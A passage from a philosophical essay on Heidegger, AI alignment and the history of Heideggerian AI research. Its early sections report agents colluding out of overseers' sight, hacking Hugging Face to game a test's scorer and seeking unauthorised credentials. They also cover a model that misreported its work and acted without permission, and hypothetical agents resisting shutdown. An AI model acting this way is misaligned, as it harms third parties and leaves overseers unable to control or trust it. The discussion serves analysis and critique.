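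But the same formula describes a mortal agent. If an agent has a probability $\gamma$ of surviving each step, its chance of reaching step $t$ is $\gamma^t$, and its expected total reward is exactly this sum. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent should act as if it had 100 steps left on average. Shakeri can reply that a system can take its own end into account without caring about it, which seems right. But in that case mortality does not explain care. A woman who learned that she would live forever would presumably still care whether her sister forgave her. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger grounds people's relation to death in care, rather than care in mortality.

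Most engineers can accept that current models lack care, whatever the reason. The dispute is over what follows.

### The argument that alignment is a pseudo-problem

Shakeri argues, in effect, that only a being with care has ends, meaning outcomes that matter to it. An AI model has no care and therefore no ends. He takes alignment to be the moral education of a mind in the making, and without such a mind, people only have to calibrate an instrument. He says nobody needs to make a calculator care about human values. The user supplies the purpose and bears the risk, and the machine does the computation. He thinks the true danger is that people who try to build a simulated mind will come to treat their own values and mortality as parameters to optimise.

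The argument works only if "end" always means an outcome that matters to somebody. But people also use the word for an outcome that a system steers towards, adjusting when something gets in the way. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an end in this sense. Kasparov cared about the match and Deep Blue did not, but it could still beat him by searching millions of possible moves a second for ones that led to a win.

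Engineers who want AI systems to pursue what people intend need "pursue" only in the sense that a chess program pursues a win. A system that reliably steers towards the wrong outcome is misaligned, whether or not the outcome matters to it. Shakeri's objection applies to some work in the field, such as Anthropic's constitution, in which the company asks Claude to have good values. That is fairly close to moral education. But engineers already make the kind of repairs he recommends, and they can do so without assuming that the model has a mind.

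### What Thomson concedes

Thomson doubts the popular stories of an AI takeover. He thinks they borrow heavily from science fiction and that their appeal reveals a nihilistic hunger for nothingness. He calls the steps from the present to a global catastrophe "hazy and amorphous at best". The only empirical basis he could find for the fear was that models sometimes acquire abilities nobody planned. GPT models, for example, learned to write computer code without explicit training in it, but he points out that their training text contained an immense amount of code.

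He sees no evidence that AI systems are learning to invent their own ends, and he asks what could motivate an intelligence that cares about nothing to do so. He finds it more plausible that they might discover surprising means or subgoals for the ends people have programmed.

The engineers' worry depends only on the part that Thomson finds plausible. Suppose a company instructs a very capable agent to keep its website online. Extra servers would help, as would the passwords to somebody else's data centre. It would also help to stop anyone from switching the agent off, since it could not then complete its task. The agent could do all of this without inventing a new end. Thomson reports a more alarming example from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, who suggested that an AI might make millions of copies of itself and divert to them the electricity that hospitals and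 water-purification plants need.

A machine's lack of care can make misalignment worse. A manager told to keep the site online no matter what would not cut off a hospital to do it, and whoever gave the order relies on her caring about hospitals. An agent that cares about nothing lacks that restraint unless somebody builds in a replacement. Haugeland's remark therefore describes the engineers' problem rather than removing it. Thomson himself says the basic worry is that a superintelligence might lack any overriding commitment to human interests.

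His complaint about the hazy steps was fair when he wrote it. Some of the early ones have since become clearer.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into in the specified way.

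OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,200 of them began leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages. Over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

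METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but METR found that within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

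OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions, but agrees that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going for days after they had the flag. METR based its conclusions on about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. That model also produced about 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. The numbers and the general course of events are probably reliable, but individual motives are less certain.

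This is mostly what Thomson thought plausible. People set the end of passing the test, and the agents found means that nobody expected. One part of the incident is harder to classify. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might be useful to the group. METR describes others that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication began because the models generalised from training in which agents work as a team. If that also explains the self-sacrifice, people gave the agents the end of helping one another but did not intend it to apply here. Whether to call it a new end is then largely a matter of wording, and engineers face the same problem either way.

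We can't tell from this whether anything mattered to the agents. The transcripts contain exclamations such as "OH MY GOD!", but a model that learned from human writing could produce these words with or without excitement. The self-sacrifice is just as ambiguous, because an agent that ends its own run may give up nothing, whereas a soldier who stays behind so that his friends can escape shows what he cares about by giving up everything he has.

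Several of OpenAI's findings support Shakeri's view of AI as equipment, because they make the breach look rather like an accident with a machine running without its guard. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that the public ChatGPT's settings could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its monitoring system, which did not cover this test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

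Shakeri's rule that a person must make irreversible decisions also seems right in this case. One agent paused because it had no authority to harm real systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

His comparison with a hammer fits less well. Heidegger's carpenter uses a hammer best when he no longer notices it, and Shakeri wants AI to be "transparent" in the same way, but people need to keep noticing a tool that can get around restrictions. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what the agents were doing.

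### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more of what the company called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission. The press accounts rest on one report in *The Wall Street Journal* and give no figures, so it is unclear how much worse the model behaved than its predecessor.

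The model had become less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Jain spoke of a trade-off, which is plausible because a system that learns to push past obstacles may push past a missing permission as readily as a difficult bug. That requires no malice, and a user who receives a false account of what an agent did is misled even if nothing intended to mislead her.

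Shakeri would call this a calibration error, and here calibration and alignment are the same work. OpenAI acted much as an instrument maker would and held the product back. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company plans further training on the same base model.

### Can training supply a substitute for care?

Shakeri's stronger point holds even if alignment is not a pseudo-problem. He imagines a hospital system that minimises costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. An engineer would say that somebody specified the wrong objective. Shakeri agrees, but adds that the system had no position from which to ask, "should I even be optimizing this?" A manager who uses software to schedule her staff may feel that something is deeply wrong even while she does it correctly, and the feeling may make her stop. He concedes that people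 often don't stop, and claims only that they can, because they have care.

This claim is too strong as a description of how recent models behave. In July, some agents declined to take part in the attack, and one wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical". Others took steps to stop the transfer of private data. Whether or not anything was at stake for them, a version of Shakeri's question came up in their transcripts, and they acted on the answer. But they were a small minority. METR counted 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, though agents commonly recognised that the activity was out of scope.

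OpenAI now trains its models to do better at this. Its automated graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. A simplified example shows what such training can achieve. Suppose an agent scores 1 for passing a test, 0 for failing, and 0.3 for stopping and explaining why. It estimates that an honest attempt has a 2 per cent chance of passing and that cheating has a 40 per cent chance. Cheating is then worth 0.4, more than stopping. Now add a monitor that catches a share $d$ of all cheating and gives it a score of −1. Cheating is worth

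$$0.4(1-d) - d = 0.4 - 1.4d$$

which falls below 0.3 once the monitor catches more than about 7 per cent. The agent will then stop.

Unfortunately, the agent will also stop when an honest attempt has a 25 per cent chance of passing, because the reward of 0.3 for stopping is more than the 0.25 it can expect from trying. This is called model laziness. If the developers lower the reward for stopping to 0.2, the agent makes the honest attempt, but the monitor now has to catch more than 14 per cent of cheating to deter it. Real models don't calculate this neatly, though training pushes them in the same direction. The example has the same kind of trade-off that Jain described.

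Developers can avoid the problem by rewarding a stop only when the task is broken, but then somebody has to know which tasks are broken. It can be hard to tell an impossible task from a very hard one, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

Even when the training works, the agent in the example stops because stopping scores better, and it would continue if it expected the monitor to catch less. Shakeri makes a similar objection to Ilya Sutskever, who suggested that emotions do for people what a value function (a learned estimate of future reward) does for a machine. Sutskever mentioned patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate endlessly over small choices. Shakeri replies that a machine can copy the function of emotion without its substance,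 which is having something at stake.

For many purposes the function is enough without the caring, just as a smoke alarm works without minding fires. The substitute is more doubtful in situations nobody foresaw, because developers can train a model only on doubts people have already had, and must hope that it generalises from them. A nurse may sense that something is wrong with a new procedure before anyone can say which rule it breaks. Researchers could test how far trained doubts extend by giving models tasks that are objectionable in unfamiliar ways. The July incident is a reason for caution, since the habit of teamwork seems to have generalised in a direction nobody wanted.

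People who care may also fail to ask Shakeri's question. On 7 July, after an outage the agents had caused, people at OpenAI approved restarting the tests, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it eventually wants severe alerts to shut runs down automatically. A machine without care can safely have the power to stop a run, because people can undo a mistaken stop. But people most need to ask Shakeri's question themselves when deciding whether to restart one.

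## AI research built on Heidegger's philosophy

In the 1970s and 1980s, a few AI researchers turned to Heidegger because their field could not explain everyday competence. Programs that proved theorems could not handle ordinary tasks in a kitchen, and *Being and Time* seemed to describe how people manage such tasks. These researchers' work is the clearest case of Heidegger's philosophy changing what AI engineers built.

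### The hammer, the breakdown and the background

When a carpenter's work is going well, he concentrates on the roof and hardly notices the hammer. Heidegger calls things that people use in this way *ready-to-hand*. If the hammer's head works loose, the carpenter stops and begins to see the hammer as an object with a weight, a handle and a fault. Heidegger calls things that people inspect in this way *present-at-hand*. Computer scientists who adopted the idea call the interruption a *breakdown*.

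The carpenter also relies on a great deal of knowledge that he is not thinking about, such as how hard to swing the hammer, how far to trust the ladder and what rain will do to the boards. He could put some of it into words, but he never learned it as a list, and any list he made would leave things out. Readers of Heidegger call this knowledge the *background*.

Most AI researchers of the 1960s assumed that people act intelligently because they have a description of the world in their heads and reason about it. From Heidegger's point of view, these researchers were treating all hammering as if it were like inspecting a broken hammer.

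### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT and then at Berkeley, based his attack on AI on this idea. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, published the first version in 1965, and his book *What Computers Can't Do* followed in 1972. Sluga's obituary, *Hubert Dreyfus* (2020), describes him as a builder of bridges between hostile camps in philosophy, though few AI researchers of the time would have seen him that way.

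He was criticising symbolic AI, in which programmers store facts as strings of symbols and write explicit rules for drawing conclusions from them. Suppose such a program looks after an old man's flat and stores ten thousand facts about it. When the man opens the kitchen window, the program should conclude that the room will cool and that the papers on the sill may blow away, without spending time on the colour of the walls or the date of his daughter's next visit. The programmers can add a rule for picking out the relevant facts. But the date is relevant if he is airing the room because his daughter hates his pipe smoke, so the program needs a second rule for deciding when the first applies, then a third for the second, and so on. AI researchers call a version of this difficulty the *frame problem*.

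Dreyfus thought people never start the regress. The old man puts a cup on the papers without considering the walls, because he is at home in the kitchen and sees it in terms of what he is doing. As Shakeri puts Dreyfus's view, the mind zeros in on what is relevant without going through the alternatives one by one. Dreyfus said the same of strong chess players, who look at the part of the board that matters and ignore nearly all the legal moves.

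### From SHRDLU to The Coordinator

SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, looked like a good answer to Dreyfus. The user typed English sentences to a simulated robot arm above a table of coloured blocks. SHRDLU analysed each sentence's grammar, turned its meaning into a small procedure, and ran the procedure on a database of every block's position, size, shape and colour. To interpret "it", the program checked which possible objects made sense. If a block was in the way of another, SHRDLU moved it first and could later explain why.

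Winograd's program worked because he had limited in advance what could happen on the table and which properties could matter, so the program never had to work out what was relevant. Researchers hoped to join such miniature worlds into larger ones, but nobody managed it. Winograd moved to Stanford, talked at length with Dreyfus and other philosophers at Berkeley, and came to think the approach itself was at fault.

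In 1971 his co-author, Fernando Flores, was a young engineer helping to run Chile's state development corporation, and he invited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to design Cybersyn, a system for managing the factories that Salvador Allende's government was nationalising. Factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, and its software raised a warning when a figure drifted outside the normal range. Beer wanted a factory to have time to solve its own problem before the warning went to the level above. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the lorries it still had. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before Beer's team had finished it. The new regime imprisoned Flores, by then a former minister, for three years. After his release he went to California and studied at Berkeley, where he came to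 Heidegger through Dreyfus.

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Winograd and Flores gave up on building machines that understand language. They argued that "in designing tools we are designing ways of being", a line that Shakeri quotes with approval. For example, a hospital that gives its doctors pagers changes what it means to be off duty, whether or not anyone intended it. A designer should therefore ask what kind of working life a program will create and which breakdowns it will cause or prevent.

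Flores's company sold a program called The Coordinator, which was built on these principles. It drew on speech act theory, the work of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle on what people do by speaking, such as promising or ordering. For example, a buyer who needs a revised drawing from an engineer sends him a "request" message with a date. The program offers him the replies that the theory allows at that point, such as promising, declining or making a counter-offer. If he promises, the program records the date. When the drawing is ready, he reports that it is complete, and the conversation closes only when the buyer declares herself satisfied. The program keeps track of who has promised what to whom, so that people notice a missed date before it delays other work, and it can do this without understanding drawings.

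### Did The Coordinator discipline its users?

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, criticised the program in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993). She argued that designers who build on speech act theory take on "an agenda of discipline and control" over the people in an organisation. Another passage, quoted by the blog inkdroid (2016), describes systems of categories as "ordering devices" that discipline people, so that refusing to use them is an act of resistance. She drew on sociologists and Michel Foucault, but "ordering" is also Heidegger's word for what enframing does.

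Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with a story about his grandfather, who started a small business and ran it out of his pocket, where he put customers' money and from which he paid suppliers. That worked with an employee or two, but as the business grew he needed systematic records, partly because the tax office required them. Standard accounts also let strangers do business with one another. Winograd thought explicit requests and promises do the same for members of large organisations who never meet. He denied that he and Flores had offered a full theory of human communication. Their question, he wrote, was "How do you design to augment people's capacity to act?"

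He also conceded that the program and its successors had worked much better for handling engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He agreed that nobody can draw up such categories well without the people whose work they describe.

In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) replied that she did not object to categories as such, but asked who creates them and for whom. She argued that The Coordinator's categories came from a managerial idea of what is wrong with organisations, yet its designers presented them as the basic structure of all human communication, and employees' other concerns were overlooked. Even if the scheme worked, she would still ask whose interests it served.

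The evidence on both sides is thin. Suchman acknowledges that she worked from the designers' writings and did not study people using the program, and Winograd gives no figures for his successes. Still, the weakness of his bookkeeping analogy helps her case. A payment has an amount whether or not anyone records it, but someone who answers a request with "I'll see what I can do" has often deliberately avoided promising. A program that presses that person to say whether they promise or decline changes the situation it records. Winograd and Flores had learned from Heidegger that nobody can list the background, yet their program turned a small part of it into a list that others could search.

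### Pengi

Philip Agre and David Chapman, graduate students at MIT in the 1980s, tried to change AI from within the field. Most of their colleagues explained action by planning, in which a program finds a sequence of steps that will reach its goal and then carries it out. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recounts how he came to doubt this by filling notebooks with episodes from his own housework, such as cutlery sliding toward the waste disposal unit while he washed up. People deal with small recurring troubles like this all day without planning to. He looked for a vocabulary among AI's critics, and Dreyfus and Suchman got him reading *Being and Time*. At first he could not understand it, because he read every book as the specification of a mechanism. He made progress once he read it as a description of what ordinary activity is like.

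He and Chapman built Pengi, a program that plays the video game Pengo. As Spector describes the game in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide. If the penguin can move in four directions or kick, a planner looking ten moves ahead has $5^{10}$ sequences to consider, nearly ten million. The bees' movements are partly random, so the planner may have to start again a moment later.

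Pengi represents things by their role for the player, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I could kick at it". A conventional program would instead give each object a name and a position, for instance bee number 7 in column 4, row 9. Agre and Chapman called Pengi's approach *deictic* representation, after the linguists' term for words like "here" and "me", whose reference depends on who is speaking. If a different bee starts chasing the player, it becomes "the bee that is chasing me", and the program can respond to it without any new rule. Pengi doesn't search for a move. A fixed network, rather like an electronic circuit, repeatedly turns what the program currently sees into a move. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes the result as "complex, apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world. Because the program represents a block as something to kick,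 it has a simple counterpart to the ready-to-hand.

Agre later judged that Pengi was not the clean alternative they had hoped for. It had no body and saw the whole maze from above, as a video game player does. Someone washing dishes has to attend only to things near the sink, but anything on Pengi's screen might matter at any time, so the program constantly had to decide where to look. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) returns to the problem more formally. It adds the conventions that agents themselves maintain to the description of an environment, and offers tools for working out how much computation these conventions save. A cook who always hangs the ladle on the same hook, for instance, never has to search for it.

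### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots that operated in the physical world, controlled by layers that each connected sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer might turn the robot away from obstacles, the next might make it wander, and a third might send it towards places it could see in the distance. A higher layer could override a lower one, but if the higher layer failed, the robot would still avoid obstacles. No part of the robot held a central map or plan. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) reports a series of mobile robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

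Philosophers have argued over how far Brooks's robots matched the title of his paper, *Intelligence without Representation*. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, finds that they contain as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that Brooks had abandoned central control, not representation. Brooks later protested that he had never banned all representation. A historical study with the same title as his paper quotes him as allowing "representations which are partial models of the world".

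Brooks wrote in the same 1991 paper that he had worked from engineering considerations alone and that Heidegger had not inspired the robots, though readers often class them as Heideggerian AI. Chapman similarly writes in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that several researchers realised independently in 1985 that activity does not require plans. Heidegger's philosophy helped Agre see this, but others reached the same conclusion without it.

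### Why Dreyfus thought Heideggerian AI had failed

In his 2007 paper *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian*, Dreyfus welcomed the attempt to do without a stored model of the world. But he argued that Brooks's robots responded only to features their designer had chosen, much as an ant responds to a scent, so the problem of relevance never arose for them. Pengi was similarly limited, because it responded to each situation according to its rules and never learned to see a block differently. A learner driver, by contrast, first hears the engine as noise, later hears it as a reason to change gear, and eventually changes gear without noticing the sound.

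Dreyfus found a more promising model in the work of Walter Freeman, a Berkeley neuroscientist who recorded electrical activity in rabbits' brains as they sniffed. When a rabbit learned to recognise a smell, activity across its olfactory bulb settled into a characteristic pattern. The pattern depended on both the chemical and what the smell meant to the rabbit. Learning a new smell also changed the patterns for old ones. Dreyfus thought this showed how experience could change what matters to an animal without adding to a list of facts.

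But he doubted that engineers could use it. He argued that a computer model of such a brain would learn to act intelligently in the human world only if somebody gave it a detailed description of a body and motives like ours. He thought that supercomputers containing such models could exist only in the imaginations of people like Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned in 2000 that intelligent robots might bring about human extinction.

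Components' *Building Heideggerian AI*, an essay on machine learning, says that Dreyfus used "Heideggerian AI" to mean showing a model many strawberries until it recognises them. Dreyfus's 2007 paper uses the term for systems like those of Brooks and Agre, which did not learn from examples. The mistake is understandable because learning from examples is much closer to what Dreyfus wanted.

### Dreyfus's predictions after language models

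Dreyfus died in 2017, a few weeks before researchers at Google published the transformer. His record as a forecaster is mixed.

| What Dreyfus argued | What has happened |
|---|---|
| The forecasts that AI's founders made for 1967 would fail | They failed. One of them, a computer as world chess champion, came true in 1997 |
| Explicit rules would never add up to common sense | Nobody has succeeded that way in more than sixty years of trying |
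| Computers would not cope with ambiguous language | Language models usually do |
| A machine needs a body and motives like ours to learn what matters in our world | Language models count strongly against it; robots leave part of it open |
| Computers lack human understanding, however well they perform | Still in dispute |

Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI, and the way machines overtook him confirms part of his account. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by what Dreyfus called "counting out", or checking possible moves one by one. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2018, learned chess by playing against itself and beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. A trained network directed its search toward promising moves, which looks a lot like what Dreyfus called "zeroing in", although it was done by calculation.

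Dreyfus's forecast for neural networks was less accurate. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart in 1988, describes two rival approaches to AI, manipulating symbols and imitating the brain. The brothers preferred the second, but suspected that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and had something like a human body. Language models have neither, yet they can tell that the old man's daughter is relevant to his window. They learned this from people who have windows and daughters, but that does not vindicate Dreyfus, who argued that the machine itself needed the body.

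Progress in AI also counts against an early paper by Agre and Chapman, which argues that abstract reasoning grows out of concrete activity and depends on it. Engineers achieved the two in the opposite order, since models could write a competent legal memo before any robot could reliably clear a table in a stranger's house. Chapman has put the paper on his website, Meaningness, with a note confessing to "intense mixed feelings".

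Dreyfus's claim about the body still has some relevance to robotics. Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action models*. Developers take a network that already handles pictures and text and train it on recordings of people steering robot arms, so that it predicts the arm's next movement much as it would the next word. The robot receives a camera image and an instruction, moves a little, then takes a new image and repeats the process. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its model RT-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of trials in unfamiliar situations, against 32 per cent for a predecessor not trained on web text and images. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though it acknowledged that they still made mistakes.

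Like Pengi and Brooks's robots, these machines constantly look again at their surroundings. But they go against Heideggerian AI by running on enormous learned representations, and Physical Intelligence's model reintroduces a little planning by writing itself a short instruction, such as to pick up a plate, before it moves. Much of their common sense about kitchens comes from text and pictures, and only some from handling plates. Dreyfus will have been partly right if progress stalls until robots learn mainly from their own bodies, but wrong here as well if more web data and recordings are enough for progress to continue.

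Shakeri concedes the engineering success and thinks the question has changed from whether a machine can do a task to what it is doing when it does it. Dreyfus made claims that a chess match could refute, and his failures were public. The new version of the critique avoids further embarrassment because it makes no prediction about what machines will be unable to do, but for the same reason it gives no grounds to expect that powerful AI is far off or impossible. Anyone who had relied on Dreyfus for reassurance in 2007 would have been badly prepared for the next fifteen years.

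### What the engineers took from Heidegger

The researchers who drew on Heidegger used the account of skilled activity in *Being and Time*, mostly to make machines more capable or offices better coordinated. His later idea that a technology might work perfectly and still impoverish its users had almost no influence on the design of Pengi.

Agre and Chapman drew on Heidegger while working in the kind of institution that a critic of enframing would have in mind. Chapman's doctoral thesis (1990), in which he moved on from Pengi to a program called Sonja, acknowledges the Defense Department's research agency as one of the laboratory's funders. A foundation that supported military research, and whose administrators came largely from a nuclear weapons laboratory, paid for Agre's first five years of graduate study. He had to sit through lunchtime speeches by Edward Teller, who helped to develop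 the hydrogen bomb, but the foundation also knowingly funded opponents of militarism, and similar funding paid for many months of reading phenomenology. Agre suspects that the Pengi paper became popular partly because military planners were turning to autonomous battlefield robots at the time. Within a few years, "autonomous agents" had become a common topic in the field, with very little input from him or Chapman.

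A Heideggerian can fairly say that the engineers used a critique of calculation to do more calculation, but some of them learned more from it than a technique. Winograd and Flores were already asking what a tool does to the people who use it when they made their remark about ways of being. Winograd also worked for many years in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that started among people alarmed about the role of computers in nuclear war. Suchman, who worked there with him, calls him a role model for thoughtful design even while attacking his program.

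Agre's colleagues used to tell him that if his alternative was so good, he should write a program that beat theirs. He came to think this demand unfair, because AI researchers used words like "planning" so loosely that they could call any successful program a planner and conclude that it was nothing new. He also gave up hope of breaking completely with existing AI, since his own programs had repeated some of the mistakes he was attacking. He proposed a *critical technical practice*, in which researchers build systems while criticising the assumptions behind them. Some technical failures are just bugs, but Agre thought researchers should treat the ones that keep coming back in new forms as symptoms of a confusion in the field, trace them to their source, and start again with a better question. He would judge a project by how honestly its researchers face its difficulties, even if their picture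 of human beings seems wrong.

Agre questioned a technical outlook for years while working inside it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can. He found this slow and lonely, though, and eventually left for the social sciences. His method also depends on having failures to learn from. It works well on a system that keeps getting stuck, but is less useful for one that does exactly what its makers wanted, the case that most worried the later Heidegger.

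In his later book *Better without AI* (2023), Chapman argues that AI can do catastrophic harm without having a mind or becoming superintelligent, and that the systems that choose what people see online are already doing some of that harm. He wants public pressure against harmful uses. He also calls for more and better science and engineering, because developers do not understand how their neural networks work and so cannot make them safe.

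## Whether the critique can tell technologies apart or guide action

Anyone who campaigns against harmful uses of AI, as Chapman wants people to do, has to distinguish those uses from harmless ones and believe that campaigning can work. Heidegger's critics say his account of technology helps with neither, because it applies equally to every modern technology and leaves people nothing to do but wait.

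### The sentence about farming

The critics' main evidence is Heidegger's comparison of farming with the gas chambers, from the second Bremen lecture of December 1949. In the English translation, *Bremen and Freiburg Lectures* (Heidegger, 2012), he says that agriculture is now "a mechanized food industry, in essence the same as the production of corpses" in the gas chambers and extermination camps. He adds that it is also the same as blockading and starving countries and producing hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union had lifted its blockade of Berlin that May, and nobody had yet built a hydrogen bomb.

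In an exchange of letters in *The New York Review of Books*, Bruce Heinly, a reader, and Peter Gordon, an American historian of ideas, disagree about the sentence's absence from "The Question Concerning Technology". Heinly thinks Heidegger made no apparent attempt to hide the remark. Gordon replies that Heidegger may have suppressed it, but that nobody has established whether he did or why.

Gordon mainly objects that the sentence equates technologies that feed people with technologies that murder them, when scientific farming keeps alive millions who would otherwise have starved. He also points out that Heidegger never writes "murder". The phrase about producing corpses suggests a machine that runs with nobody responsible for it. Gordon finds Heidegger's private notebooks worse still, because there Heidegger blamed the Jews for helping to spread the "empty rationality" of the technological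 age, so that in his view the victims embody the outlook that destroyed them.

Even some sympathetic readers were appalled. The French philosopher Philippe Lacoue-Labarthe accepted that the extermination had something to do with technology, but he found the sentence scandalously inadequate because it does not mention that the Nazis were exterminating the Jews.

Defenders of Heidegger, among them Julian Young, answer that things can be the same in essence without being morally the same. They can also cite "The Danger", the third Bremen lecture, in which Heidegger says that the hundreds of thousands of people killed in the camps became pieces of stock in the manufacture of corpses. On this reading, he was condemning the camps for treating people as material and warning that the same outlook was present in places that looked harmless.

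The sentence still means something under this defence, since the camps' administrators did treat people as inventory. But if two things can share an essence although one feeds people and the other murders them, we learn nothing about whether to build an AI system from the fact that it has the essence of modern technology. A critic can't use the shared essence to alarm people about AI and then answer objections to the comparison by saying it was never about how bad things are.

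Some people think industrial farming is a moral catastrophe because of what it does to animals. Their argument depends on the details of cages and slaughterhouses, whereas Heidegger's sentence is about tending fields.

### Design, use and politics

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg generalised the complaint in *Questioning Technology* (1999). According to Thomson's *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology* (2000), Feenberg thinks Heidegger proved that technology is not a neutral instrument but overlooked the particular technical choices behind, for example, the deskilling of work. In the talk *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg argues that theories like Heidegger's "fail to discriminate significantly different realizations of technical principles". Under such theories, technology looks like destiny, and reformers can only make adjustments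 at its edges.

One of Feenberg's examples, taken from the sociologist Bruno Latour, is the speed bump. A town that wants drivers to slow down outside a school can put up a sign, which leaves the decision to them, or build a bump, which forces them to slow down. Either way, the town is calculating and treating traffic as something to regulate, but the bump gives drivers less freedom and also slows ambulances. Feenberg wants more people to have a say in such choices, and in *Critical Constructivism* he stresses how much capitalism influences them now.

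A technology's effects depend on its use as well as its design. Feenberg's *Heidegger, Marcuse and the Critique of Technology* retells the story of an Aboriginal community in Australia where only men owned stone axes, and lent them to women and children. Missionaries gave steel axes to anyone who helped at the mission, which upset the community's hierarchy, its trade and even its beliefs about the cosmos. The same steel axe causes no such upheaval in a suburban garage, so the harm came largely from who gave the axes to whom.

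Two other philosophers made related complaints after studying devices more closely. Don Ihde distinguished several ways of relating to devices. People see through their glasses, read a thermometer, deal with a cash machine almost as if it were another person, and hardly notice the central heating. He thought the idea of a single essence of technology hides these differences, and that people in different places can use the same device quite differently. Peter-Paul Verbeek objected that Heidegger always traces a device back to the outlook that made it possible and so never examines what the device does. In Verbeek's best-known case, the ultrasound scan in pregnancy presents the fetus as a patient whose measurements may be abnormal, and makes the parents responsible for deciding what to do about any abnormality. Skarulskis reports that some critics would replace the philosophy of technology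 with a philosophy of technologies, in the plural.

Thomson replies with his historical reading of "essence", which puts Heidegger closer to Feenberg's own approach than Feenberg admits. His second reply, *What's Wrong with Being a Technological Essentialist* (2000), separates three charges against Heidegger: that he treats the essence of technology as timeless, that he gives technology a life of its own, and that he puts all devices on one level. The historical reading answers the charge of timelessness but not the charge that he puts all devices on one level, because an outlook can be recent and still apply to every device of its time. Thomson responds to that last charge by saying that Heidegger did not have to reject devices wholesale, which is true but doesn't help anyone choose among them.

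Thomson does offer two examples of telling technologies apart. Heidegger called a motorway interchange a "thing", his honorific term for something that, like the jug, puts people in touch with a world of meaning, so he could see more than stock in modern engineering. The Amish, who Thomson thinks may have achieved what Heidegger called a free relation to technology, sometimes live with a new device for years before deciding whether to keep it. They have accepted electric barbecues and rejected cars.

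The Amish sort technologies by asking, in words Thomson quotes, "what will build solidarity and what will pull them apart". They could ask this without the idea of enframing, and a community that cared most about its children's health could sort the same devices differently. Thomson's reply therefore clears Heidegger of the accusation that he hated machines, but the sorting depends on a value that people hold independently of his critique.

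Feenberg also keeps the concept. In *Constructivism and technology critique*, a reply to his critics, he says he keeps the analysis of "the basic technical relation to reality" and adds historical study of the systems people actually build. This seems the right way to divide the work, though it means accepting that the analysis alone cannot distinguish one system from another.

### Three kinds of AI

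We can test the concept on three AI systems. A protein-structure model predicts the shape a chain of amino acids will fold into, which helps biologists find where a drug could attach. A companion chatbot talks to a lonely person as a friend would. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack.

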